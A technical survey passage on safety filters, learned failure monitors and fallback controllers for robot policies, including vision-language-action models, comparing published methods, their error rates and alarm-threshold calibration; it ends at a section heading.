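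The safety filter UNISafe trains several networks to predict the next latent state. Their predictions tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in unfamiliar ones. UNISafe counts strong disagreement as a failure in itself, so the safety policy learns to avoid situations that the model can't predict. It sets the limit on disagreement by conformal prediction, which here means measuring disagreement in held-out runs and choosing a level that most of them stay below. This bounds how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but not how many dangerous situations it misses.

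In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, the robot failed in 41% without a filter, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. Safe successes rose from 58% without a filter to 68% with the original filter and 72% with UNISafe. When 50 Jenga runs that had ended in a collapse were replayed on a real robot arm, the tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the original filter.

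However, networks that learn from the same data can all make the same mistake. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) finds that long predictions in one popular type of world model drift back towards familiar states. The networks then disagree less even as their predictions get further from reality. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) also finds that uncertainty estimates based on a model's predictions stay low for things the model has never encountered, and proposes learning the uncertainty as part of the world model instead.

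In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery patch on which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The UNISafe filter's networks barely disagreed on the patch, and the car hit an obstacle.

After every step, Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the gap between the predicted latent state and the one encoded from the new camera image. It uses recent gaps to set a radius around the next prediction, then takes the lowest value it can find within that radius. While the predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes. On the slippery patch the gap grew quickly, and the filter steered the car away in time.

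They also ran 480 hardware tests, in which an arm replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When they delayed the camera images by ten steps, or two-thirds of a second, their filter rescued twice as many of the failing throws as the best competing filter. Their filter took 40 ms per step, compared with 18 ms for the original latent filter. That is fast enough for their arm, which takes 15 commands a second, but too slow for a robot that takes 50.

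UNISafe was still the safest filter in one of Cao and Bansal's simulated tests, which disturbed the timing of the world model's inputs and predictions. But it often stalled, while their filter finished more of the tasks. Their filter also has to observe an error before it can respond, so it would be little help with a bag that tears at the first pull.

### Hazards missing from the latent state

A filter also can't avoid a danger that its latent state leaves out. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a simulated robot that had to avoid overheating on a hot plate. A filter trained with infrared images moved the robot off the plate in time. One trained only on ordinary camera images learned to keep it there, because the robot showed no visible sign of overheating while it stayed, even though it did overheat.

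Sometimes the hazard is visible in the image but the encoder doesn't record it. An encoder that learns only to predict the next latent state can predict it well without recording everything in view. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested this with a ball in a simulated maze where a block could be in any of several places. The test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. A good filter should refuse the push only in the dangerous scene.

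| Source of the latent state | Pairs judged correctly | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0% | 30% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels as well | 10% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 86% | 16% | 72% |

The world model's encoder had discarded almost all information about the block, and adding safety labels to its training barely helped. A separate encoder made the filter more accurate and less disruptive to the task. With it, the ball reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and the share of episodes ending in a collision fell from 48% to about 7%. This is only one simple maze, so a separate encoder may not always help this much. But the paired test is easy to repeat in other systems, since a builder only needs to move one hazard, keep everything else the same, and check whether the filter's decision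 changes.

### Changing the rule at run time

The Skittles filter protects only against spills, and a new rule would require new labels and more training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the rule with a picture of the unwanted outcome, such as chocolates lying in a certain part of the table. The margin then depends on how closely the current scene resembles the picture. During training, any image in the data can serve as the forbidden outcome, so the filter learns to handle many possible rules.

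On a real robot arm that swept sweets across a table, AnySafe protected an area that lay between two of the areas covered by three specialised filters, none of which treated it as forbidden. AnySafe still needs pictures like those the world model was trained on, so a user couldn't forbid an outcome completely new to the model.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* instead uses written rules, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". Its filter works on the internal representation of π0.5. In a simulated pick-and-place task, the filter cut the collision rate from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, the collision rate fell only from 84% to 72%, while the share of dirt wiped away dropped from 62% to 6%. Giving the filter exact object positions instead of images left the pick-and-place collision rate at 46%, so poor perception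 can't fully explain the remaining collisions.

The filter did respond to the wording of the rule. When the team steered the arm straight at an object in the pick-and-place scenes, the arm touched it in 26% of runs if the rule named that object and 74% if it didn't. With objects that were new to the filter, there was hardly a difference (52% and 60%). These results are too weak to rely on in a kitchen, where written rules would be very convenient.

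### What remains of the guarantee

Exact reachability comes with a proof much like the shield's. If the dynamics, the margin function and the value function are all correct, a robot that starts with *V* at zero or above can stay safe forever. In a latent filter, all three are learned and may be wrong. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfectly computed value function would offer assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

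*Latent Safety Filters* (2026) examines when a proof about the latent state carries over to the real system. For linear systems, roughly, any safety-relevant information that the encoder discards must either show up in later observations or fade away by itself. Otherwise, no safety margin is large enough to make the proof carry over. A robot can also behave well in every test without any basis for a safety guarantee. In the paper's experiments, the cart stayed on its track with 59 of 60 learned encoders, but none of the ordinary encoders allowed a useful estimated safety bound. Of the 30 encoders that were also trained to output the safety-relevant quantity, 29 allowed one.

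Other papers offer statistical bounds on parts of the filter. Cao and Bansal prove one for their radius, but it is quite loose and limits prediction errors, not spills. With their hardware settings, there is at least a 75% chance that the prediction error exceeds the radius in no more than a fraction 0.45 + 17/N of the steps in an N-step run, which is 62% for a run of 100 steps.

The bound that Mootz and colleagues use is closer to what a builder needs. A classifier scores how dangerous each action is, and the filter refuses any action whose score reaches a threshold. The team set the threshold at the 11th-lowest score among 598 actions known to be hazardous. A new hazardous action then has at most a 2% chance of getting through. This bound holds even if the classifier is poor, but the filter will then refuse more safe actions.

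The bound holds only if the builder fixes the encoder and classifier before choosing the threshold, and if new hazards resemble the ones used to set it. The second condition is doubtful even in the team's own planning test, because they set the threshold with random actions and then applied it to a planner's actions. The 2% applies to each hazardous action separately, so if a policy proposes 50 of them, one may well get through.

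Finally, the bound is an average over all hazards. The filter that used the world model's latent state let through only 1.8% of hazards overall, but 15% of those caused by the block. The walls caused most of the hazards, so the overall rate stayed low. A builder can bound the rate for each type of hazard by setting a separate threshold for each, but a 2% bound then needs at least 49 recorded examples of every type.

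## Detecting failure with learned monitors

The filters described so far guard against hazards that someone identified in advance, by writing a rule, measuring a distance or labelling photos of spilled sweets. They let many other failures through. A kitchen robot can miss the handle of a cup three times in a row, put plates in the wrong cupboard or stop halfway to the sink without issuing a dangerous command.

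A learned failure monitor can catch failures nobody wrote a rule for, because it learns from recordings of successful runs, and in some designs failed ones too. It raises an alarm when its score for the current run passes a threshold. The alarm doesn't change the robot's commands, so it helps only if something else then stops the robot, retries the step or calls a person.

A learned monitor can compute a failure score from the agent's commands, the policy's internal features, the camera video or a prediction of what the next commands will do.

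### Comparing each plan with the last one

A robot running π0.7 executes only 15 or 25 of the 50 commands in each chunk, so the next chunk covers 35 or 25 time steps that the previous one had already planned. When the policy is doing well, the two plans for those steps should roughly agree.

The simplest way to measure disagreement is to average the squared differences between the old and new plans. Suppose the old plan put the gripper 3 cm and then 4 cm to the left of a vase's centre. If the new plan puts it 3.1 cm and then 4.2 cm to the left, the disagreement is (0.1² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.025. If the new plan puts it 1 cm and then 2 cm to the right, the disagreement is (4² + 6²)/2 = 26.

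A policy may have good reasons to change its mind, though, since both ways round the vase are fine. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, tried to allow for this in a monitor called Sentinel. The half of Sentinel that checks the commands is called STAC, and it works like this:

1. At each call, the policy generates a whole batch of possible chunks instead of one.
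2. STAC compares the new batch with the previous one over the moments they share, using a statistical distance between the two sets. If the policy was equally likely to go left or right both times, the distance is small.
3. It adds up these distances over the run, so a policy that is slightly jittery throughout also stands out.
4. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold taken from successful runs.

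STAC needs no examples of failure. In a simulated task with two robots closing boxes of unfamiliar sizes, it detected 99% of failures and raised no alarm in 93% of successful runs. But it can't detect a robot that consistently follows a bad plan. When Agia and colleagues tested situations in which the robots mostly stalled or drifted off smoothly, STAC detected only 44% of failures.

The batches also take time. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) measured 67 ms for a call to π0.5 alone and 224 ms with STAC.

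*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs no extra batches of output from the policy. It uses the squared difference between two chunks of commands the policy has already produced, plus the overall size of the commands in the current chunk, because oversized corrections often come before a failure. A small network with a memory of earlier steps estimates the probability of failure from the elapsed time, the task description and these two numbers in about 3 ms. ActProbe needs failed runs to learn from, but it doesn't need access to the policy's internals, so it could work with a model behind a cloud service.

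It is unclear whether comparing batches is worth the extra computation. When Agia and colleagues tested a pushing task with several good routes, a simple distance between sampled plans did much worse than STAC. Huang and colleagues found the opposite on simulated household tasks, where comparing single chunks worked better than comparing batches.

How well a monitor detects failure may depend heavily on the policy. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) ran the monitor STAC on the same simulated benchmark with two vision-language-action models (VLAs). On a precision–recall score where 1 is perfect, STAC averaged 1.00 with X-VLA and 0.45 with π0.5, so builders can't assume that a monitor that works well on one policy will work on another.

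ActProbe did poorly in its only test on a real robot. Huang and colleagues trained the monitor on a simulated arm, then used it without retraining on a humanoid that had to pick up a pear or a milk carton. It judged 11 of 24 runs correctly, about what a coin toss would achieve. Two rival monitors did worse, judging five and one correctly.

### Reading the policy's internal features

A policy's network computes thousands of internal values, called features, as it turns an image into a command. Some monitors check whether these features resemble ones seen before. FAIL-Detect, a 2025 system, learns how likely different observations are in successful runs and treats unlikely ones as a warning. FIPER, from the same year, combines a novelty score for the observation with a measure of how much a batch of sampled actions varies.

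A robot can still succeed in an unfamiliar situation, however. In the box-closing test, Agia and colleagues tried three monitors that flag unfamiliar features, and all three raised false alarms in every successful run with an unfamiliar box. A general-purpose robot constantly encounters new objects, so such a monitor would keep raising false alarms.

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, instead train a small network to tell failing runs from successful ones. When they plotted the features of one VLA, failing runs from different tasks ended up in the same region, which they call the "failure zone". One version of SAFE takes the features *e* from the policy's last layer at each step, turns them into a number between 0 and 1, and adds these up:

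*s*<sub>t</sub> = σ(*g*(*e*<sub>1</sub>)) + σ(*g*(*e*<sub>2</sub>)) + … + σ(*g*(*e*<sub>t</sub>)).

Here *g* is the small network and σ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the score in failed runs and lowers it in successful ones. Each run needs only one label, success or failure. SAFE adds less than 1 ms per call.

Gu and colleagues evaluated SAFE mainly by ROC-AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would score 50%. Across four combinations of policy and simulator, SAFE averaged 78% on tasks it had not been trained on, while the best alternative averaged 74%. SAFE also did best on a real robot arm, where the team tested 13 tasks with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each.

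The single label per run is convenient but misleading. If a robot picks up a carrot perfectly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE's training treats the good grasp as part of the failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, fix this by training on the peak of each run. For a failed run and a successful one, the penalty is

max(0, *m* − (peak score in the failed run) + (peak score in the successful run)),

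where *m* is the gap they want between the two peaks. The network is free to find the bad moment anywhere in the failed run. A second penalty finds the step where the score rises most sharply and pushes the average score after it above the average before it.

This approach's balanced accuracy was about 19 percentage points higher than that of labelling every step as a failure, with the same features and run-level labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so guessing gets 50%.

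SAFE and Hide-and-Seek both need failed runs, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect. Seligmann and colleagues' monitor, VLA-FAIL, does without them. It compares the current features *f* with the data used to fine-tune the policy, using the Mahalanobis distance

*D*² = (*f* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*f* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the average of the features in that data and Σ describes how much they vary, separately and together. If a feature averages 10 and usually varies by 2, a reading of 16 gives *D*² = 9. If it usually varies by 6, the same reading gives only 1. In a flow-matching policy, the features also depend on the random noise that each chunk starts from, so VLA-FAIL always computes them from the same noise.

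VLA-FAIL also measures how much successive action chunks disagree, relative to the arm's speed, and raises an alarm if either this score or the feature distance is too high. The feature distance was better at catching robots that kept retrying the same movement, while chunk disagreement was better at catching jerky motion. On six real tasks, the combination did about as well as monitors that are much slower. It lengthened each π0.5 call only from 77 to 78 ms. Seligmann and colleagues say that VLA-FAIL can still miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

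Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use the features to estimate how much of the task is left. They label each moment of a successful run with the share of time remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and fit a linear formula that predicts this from the features. During a run, the score is

(estimated share remaining) − (1 − *t*/*μ*<sub>T</sub>),

where *t* is the time so far and *μ*<sub>T</sub> is the average length of a successful run. If such runs take 20 seconds, the robot should be half done after 10. If the probe estimates that 80% is left, the score is 0.3.

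This monitor is simple, and its alarms are easy to understand because a high score means the robot is behind schedule. But it penalises every slow run. At 30 seconds, the scheduled amount of the task remaining is −50%, so the score is 0.5 even if the probe correctly reads zero. A robot that takes extra time to work around a person in its way may therefore trigger an alarm.

### Asking a vision-language model to watch

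A robot that puts the plates in the wrong cupboard may still move smoothly, produce familiar features and finish on time. Noticing the mistake requires understanding the task. The other half of Sentinel therefore gives a vision-language model the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model reasons in text and then answers "ok" or "failure".

When Agia and colleagues gave GPT-4o only a single image, it reported failure in every box-closing run, including the successful ones. With video, it correctly passed 91% of the successful runs. Its answers took 14 seconds on average, so they use it to detect slow failures and STAC for sudden ones. Adding GPT-4o to STAC raised the share of failures caught from 44% to 93% and the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

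On a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught 8 of 10 failures and GPT-4o caught 9. Together they caught all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successful runs. With only 10 failures tested, their true combined detection rate could be as low as about 70%.

Vision-language models have trouble with details of position. *RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2025 on simulated mishaps. The table gives each monitor's ROC-AUC.

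| Monitor | Gripper fails to close | Object slips | Arm heads for the wrong compartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 89% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 86% | 52% |
| Claude 4.5 | 88% | 86% | 53% |
| FAIL-Detect | 79% | 67% | 66% |

All three models were good at detecting a bad grip but no better than chance at detecting the wrong compartment. Newer models may do better. Zhou and colleagues' own monitor, RC-NF, tracks the outlines of the objects and the position of the arm, and checks whether they move together as they do in successful demonstrations. It averaged about 8 points higher than the best of the three models and responds in under 100 ms.

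Another approach is to train a vision-language model on failures. Real failures are scarce, so *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia et al., 2025) creates them from successful demonstrations. In simulation, it changes the robot's actions, for example so that the gripper never closes. For real recordings, it keeps the images but changes the instruction, so a video of a robot correctly moving a spoon becomes an example of failing to move a fork. The resulting dataset has over 36,000 examples, about half of them failures.

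Guardian, a model with 8 billion parameters, receives images from before and after a step and judges whether the step succeeded. On three sets of real-world examples that it hadn't trained on, it was right 86%, 77% and 85% of the time, compared with 80%, 77% and 79% for GPT-4o. Using Sentinel's video prompt with GPT-4o didn't help, and on the third set it lowered accuracy to 66%.

When Guardian detects a failed grasp, the orchestrator can repeat it before moving on, which raised task success in Pacaud and colleagues' tests. But Guardian checks each step only after it has ended, so it can't stop a robot from lowering a phone into the sink.

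### Predicting where the next commands lead

Most monitors assess the run so far. A gripper 3 cm from a glass may look fine in every image, but whether it will knock the glass over depends on the chunk of actions the policy has just produced. ReAP, by Liu and colleagues, evaluates that chunk before the robot executes it.

ReAP uses a detector and a predictor. The detector compresses the camera images into a short list of numbers and estimates the current risk from them. The predictor takes that list and the planned commands, and estimates what the list will be after the robot carries them out. The detector's last layer then scores the predicted list the same way it scores one computed from real images. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk is too high.

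The predictor is a small world model, like the ones in latent safety filters. But ReAP only estimates whether the scene will look like a failing one after the planned commands finish, not whether failure could still be avoided.

Liu and colleagues checked that the predictor uses the commands. When they gave it a chunk from a different run of the same task, its balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. With all commands set to zero during training and testing, it fell to 60%.

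The full monitor had the best overall score for accuracy and speed in all four simulated settings and in two of three real-robot tasks. The detector takes about 10 ms, and the predictor adds about 14 ms to each policy call. ReAP needs failed runs for training, and its training labels are crude because Liu and colleagues raise the target risk steadily from 0 to 1 over every failed run, regardless of when the mistake happened.

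### Setting the alarm threshold

The threshold determines how often a monitor raises false alarms. Most of these teams set it with conformal prediction, which uses recorded successful runs to limit the false alarm rate. Suppose a builder has 99 successful runs that the monitor didn't train on, and will accept false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs.

1. Run the monitor on all 99 recordings and write down the highest score in each.
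2. Sort these 99 peaks from lowest to highest.
3. Use the 95th smallest as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever the score goes above it.

In general, with *n* runs and a limit of *α*, the threshold is the peak in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Here the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95.

If the next successful run is like the recorded ones, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The peak exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5% probability.

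This calibration works for any monitor and any distribution of scores, but limiting the false-alarm rate to 5% requires at least 19 successful runs, and limiting it to 1% requires at least 99. Agia and colleagues calibrated the chair-pushing test on 10 successful runs, too few for a limit below 1 in 11, or about 9%. With 99 runs, the 5% limit applies to the average over all the sets of runs the builder might have recorded. For one particular set, the true false-alarm rate will usually be between 2% and 10%.

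Two monitors that run side by side have to share the false-alarm limit. If each is allowed 5%, their combined false-alarm rate can reach 10%. To keep the combined rate within 5%, each should be allowed 2.5%, which requires at least 39 calibration runs.

A monitor with a constant threshold can be slow to react if scores are normally low at the start of a run and higher later. Gu and colleagues and Park, Li and colleagues therefore use a threshold that changes over time, set so that at most a share *α* of successful runs ever cross it. Seligmann and colleagues prefer a constant threshold because their runs vary a lot in length, so the tenth second of one run may correspond to the thirtieth of another.

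The limit holds only for runs like the recorded ones, so it no longer applies when the robot moves to a new kitchen, gets a new task or receives an updated policy from its provider. Gu and colleagues set their thresholds using familiar tasks and then tested the monitor on new ones, a realistic test that the proof doesn't cover.

The limit also does not cover missed failures. A monitor that outputs random numbers can satisfy it while catching only about 5% of failures. Agia and colleagues point out that bounding the misses requires recorded examples of failures. Mootz and colleagues had such examples for their latent filter, so they could limit how many hazardous actions it let through.

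### A day of alarms

Suppose a robot does 400 runs a day, 2% of them fail, and the monitor catches 90% of failures but also raises false alarms in 5% of successful runs. Each day, it catches about 7 of the 8 failures and raises about 20 false alarms in the 392 successful runs. The person on duty therefore gets about 27 alarms a day, nearly three-quarters of them false.

The same monitor appears much more reliable when failures are common.

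| Share of runs that fail | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are true | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 | 20 | 27% | 1 |
| 10% | 36 | 18 | 67% | 4 |
| 50% | 180 | 10 | 95% | 20 |

Most research tests fall near the bottom of this table. The policies that Park, Li and colleagues monitored in simulation failed in 16% to 60% of runs, and Gu and colleagues' real-robot data was half failures by design. No one would deploy a robot that fails that often, so a monitor's alarms will usually be less trustworthy in deployment than in published tests.

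Many papers also use false-alarm limits that are too high for a builder to accept. ActProbe's default limit is 15%, and the balanced accuracies for Hide-and-Seek are averages over limits of 15%, 20% and 25%. At 20%, the monitor would raise 78 false alarms a day on the robot in this example. A 1% limit would cut this to about 4, but the monitor would catch fewer failures and catch them later.

### Why good scores in hindsight can mean noisy warnings

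*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, June 2026) shows that a monitor with a high ROC-AUC can still be far from a usable alarm. Mahato and Ren ran OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, on five LIBERO tasks and covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut the success rate from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear monitor on the network's internal values to recognise the last steps before a failure.

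In a retrospective test on failed runs, the monitor scored a step shortly before the failure above an earlier one 97.2% of the time. A score based on how much the policy's actions changed when the image was slightly disturbed did so 49.6% of the time, no better than guessing.

Mahato and Ren then set a threshold and counted warnings in runs with a normal image. The monitor gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run. Some were probably justified, since OpenVLA had failed in 43 of 100 such runs in the main test. But a person who gets about three warnings per run will soon stop checking them.

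Many of the monitor's false alarms come from its threshold, which was set at the 95th percentile of individual step scores, not of the highest score in each run. In a run of 300 steps, 15 can exceed the threshold even when nothing is wrong. Setting the threshold from each run's highest score would have produced far fewer false alarms, but the monitor would also have caught fewer failures.

The 97.2% figure is optimistic because Mahato and Ren trained and tested the monitor on runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. It fell to 68.9% when they shifted the image sideways instead of covering it.

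ROC-AUC is a poor measure of live performance. It averages over all thresholds, including ones that produce far too many false alarms. It also doesn't account for how rare failures are. At the same ROC-AUC, a monitor's alarms can be mostly true or mostly false depending on how often failures occur, as in the table above.

An evaluation that uses a monitor's peak score over a whole run can reward a monitor that gives no warning. For example, a monitor could only count seconds. Successful runs end when the task is done, while failed runs often continue until the time limit. If all the failed runs did so, the counter would score each of them above every successful run and get 100%, but it couldn't distinguish them until the successful runs had ended. SAFE's and STAC's scores also add up over time, so some of their accuracy in hindsight may come from run length.

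Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating ROC-AUC from only the first quarter of each run. On unseen tasks, SAFE's average ROC-AUC was 65% and ActProbe's was 74%. ActProbe's lead suggests commands give an earlier warning than internal features, but even 74% is low for an alarm that would interrupt a robot's work.

### Choosing a monitor

The main practical differences are the training data, the access to the policy and the running time.

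| Monitor | Needs failed runs? | What it reads | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, STAC half | No | Many sampled chunks per call | About 157 ms |
| Sentinel, video half | No | Camera video | About 14 s |
| ActProbe | Yes | Chunks already produced | 3 ms |
| SAFE | Yes | Internal features | Under 1 ms |
| Hide-and-Seek | Yes | Internal features | 1 ms |
| VLA-FAIL | No, but needs the fine-tuning data | Internal features and chunks | 1–3 ms |
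| Progress Probes | No | Internal features | Very little |
| Guardian | Yes, but can make its own | Images before and after a step | One call to an 8-billion-parameter model |
| ReAP | Yes | Camera images and the planned chunk | About 10 ms, plus 14 ms per call |

Warning times are hard to compare because a monitor can warn early by raising alarms at random. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the fastest monitor raised its alarm after 16% of the run on average, but its balanced accuracy was 53%. With OpenVLA, ReAP raised its alarm after an average of 33% of the run and SAFE after 64%, counting a missed failure as 100%. With π0, the two were about equally fast.

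Monitors that only detect novelty tend to do badly on unseen tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained monitors on three of six tasks and tested them on the other three, repeating this for every possible split. FAIL-Detect's ROC-AUC was 90% when it was trained on all six tasks, but 63% on new ones. SAFE's fell only from 93% to 90%. ReAP's main tests don't separate familiar tasks from new ones, so its results may not hold for new tasks.

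Published results for SAFE differ sharply. It looks excellent in Bhardwaj and colleagues' results, but Huang and colleagues found it weak early in a run. Park, Li and colleagues tested SAFE with the same policy (π0.5) and simulator (VLABench) as Bhardwaj and colleagues. On new tasks, they measured a balanced accuracy of 64% for the version described above. A second version, which uses a network with memory, got 48%, no better than guessing, although Bhardwaj and colleagues had reported a ROC-AUC of 86% for it.

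Different measures probably explain part of this gap. Unlike ROC-AUC, balanced accuracy requires a threshold, and a threshold set on familiar tasks can be wrong for new ones even if the monitor still ranks runs well. The two teams may also have used different tasks and training runs.

With OpenVLA on LIBERO's long tasks, Park, Li and colleagues measured SAFE's balanced accuracy at 82% on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones, while Liu and colleagues, who included stricter false-alarm limits down to 5%, measured it at 69%. The difference in measurement can't explain the whole gap, because both teams got 87% with π0 on the same tasks. SAFE's performance seems to depend heavily on the policy and the recorded runs, so beating it in one paper is weak evidence that a new monitor is better in general.

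Bhardwaj and colleagues report that Progress Probes detect failures with a ROC-AUC of 79% in simulation and 78% on real robots, which they say matches or exceeds rivals including SAFE. But SAFE scores 93% for whole runs in simulation in their own comparison, so the 79% presumably comes from a different measure. The probe's clear advantage is that it needs no failed runs.

If a policy runs behind a cloud service, only monitors that read commands or images will work. ActProbe needs the least compute of these, but its results on the humanoid suggest that it needs failed runs from the robot it will monitor. If the policy's features are accessible but no failures have been recorded, VLA-FAIL is a sensible start. Any of the fast monitors still needs a vision-language model alongside it to catch a robot that smoothly performs the wrong task.

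In nearly all these experiments, a run counts as a success if the robot finishes the task, even if its arm breaks a glass on the way. A monitor that learns from runs like this will treat breaking glasses as normal, and any of these runs that score high will also raise the alarm threshold. A builder who wants alarms about harm has to label these runs as failures and keep them out of the calibration set, whichever monitor they use.

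## Acting on an alarm

The builder has to decide in advance what the robot does when a monitor raises an alarm or a safety filter finds no safe command. The robot can stop, hand over to a simpler controller that engineers trust, correct the policy and carry on, or ask a person. Any of these can make things worse in some situations, and most work only if they start early enough.

Learned monitors often leave little time to act. On six simulated tasks, Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the share of failing runs that each monitor had flagged by a given point in the run, at a threshold that also flagged 5% of successful runs. The last column shows how far into a failing run the alarm came, on average.

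| Monitor | Flagged by 25% of the run | By 50% | By 75% | By the end | Average alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% | 60% of the way through |
| SAFE | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% | 75% |
| SAFE with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% | 53% |

Halfway through a task, even the best of these detectors had missed almost two-thirds of the failures. An alarm may go off only after the harm is done, for example when a dropped plate is already on the floor, so the response often has to limit the damage instead of preventing it.

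### Stopping, and being able to stay stopped

Stopping the agent requires no understanding of the task and works with any policy. It is a good default for a slow arm above a table. But Könighofer and colleagues point out that a runtime enforcer can't halt the environment. For example, water keeps flowing if the arm freezes while pouring from a kettle.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a better target called a backup set, a collection of safe states within which a given controller can keep the system indefinitely. For a ground vehicle, it might be standing still in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup set might be a circle it can keep flying, and a spacecraft's might be a set of safe orbits.

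A humanoid standing on both feet may be in its backup set, but in mid-stride it usually isn't, because it is already falling towards its next foothold. Cutting the power or freezing the joints at that point will make it topple, perhaps onto the person it was about to hit. To stop safely, it has to finish the step and then stand or crouch, which needs working motors, sensors and balance control throughout. An emergency button that only cuts the power therefore suits an arm bolted to the floor much better than a walking robot.

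A car that halts in a junction can physically stay there for hours, but it may be blocking an ambulance. Builders should check whether the robot could stay in each stopping position for an hour without anyone coming to harm.

### Handing over to a trusted controller

The usual design for a handover is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In a kitchen robot, the VLA would be the high-performance controller, and the backup wouldn't need to be good at clearing the counter. Hobbs and colleagues count Simplex as one kind of runtime assurance, which also includes barrier filters.

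The hard part is the timing, because the switch has to act while the backup can still recover. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule as

*u* = *u*<sub>policy</sub> if the predicted next state is in *R*, and *u* = *u*<sub>backup</sub> otherwise.

*R* is the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe. The value function in a latent safety filter assumes the best possible actions from now on, but *R* depends on what this particular backup can do. If the backup is weak, *R* is small and the switch has to act earlier.

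Suppose a robot on wheels is moving at 1.5 m/s towards a person who is standing still, and its backup brakes at 3 m/s². Braking takes 1.5² ÷ (2 × 3) = 0.375 m, or 37.5 cm. The switch checks each command before the robot executes it for Δ = 0.05 seconds. With a gap *d*, a speed *v* and a commanded acceleration *a*, the command may pass if

*d* − *v*Δ − ½*a*Δ² ≥ (*v* + *a*Δ)² ÷ (2 × 3).

The left side is the gap after the step, and the right side is the distance the robot would then need to stop.

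| Gap now | Policy's command | Gap after the step | Distance needed to stop | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | Speed up at 3 m/s² | 52.1 cm | 45.4 cm | Policy |
| 50 cm | Speed up at 3 m/s² | 42.1 cm | 45.4 cm | Backup |
| 50 cm | Keep the same speed | 42.5 cm | 37.5 cm | Policy |
| 44 cm | Keep the same speed | 36.5 cm | 37.5 cm | Backup |

In the second row, the robot can still stop with 12.5 cm to spare if it brakes at once. After one more step of speeding up, it would hit the person.

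This calculation leaves out delay. If the switch relies on camera images that are half a second old, the robot may be 75 cm closer to the person than it appears, which is twice its braking distance. A slow monitor therefore can't trigger this kind of handover unless the builder adds the delay to the margin.

*R* is difficult to calculate for anything more complicated than a braking cart. Engineers can compute it in advance, which makes the check at run time fast. But for complex systems they usually have to settle for a region much smaller than the true one, so the backup takes over when it doesn't need to. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) criticizes methods that approximate the region with a single fixed ellipsoid for this reason. Engineers can instead simulate the backup at every step and check that it reaches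 a backup set without breaking a rule on the way. Hobbs and colleagues note that this handles changing surroundings better, but the predictions may become less accurate the further ahead they go.

The system also needs a rule for returning control to the policy. If it returns control as soon as the state is safe again, the policy may head straight back toward the unsafe state, and control will flip back and forth. A latched switch instead keeps the backup in control until the system meets a set condition. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the system must be both safe and stable. With a VLA, the system should also discard the rest of the old action chunk, because the policy planned it from a position the robot has since left.

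The safety argument for Simplex, like a shield's proof, doesn't depend on the policy. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't need to repeat the verification when the main controller changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise recommends limiting what the learned controller is allowed to do instead of trying to verify all of it. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with runtime assurance.

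For household robots, the biggest obstacle is the lack of a trusted backup controller. Nobody has a simple, proven one for a task like putting down an open bag of flour. The backup may have to be cruder, such as moving the arm back along the path it just took. That path was clear a moment ago, so retracing it is reasonable unless someone has moved into it or the arm has picked up something bulky.

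### An aircraft that recovered without its pilot

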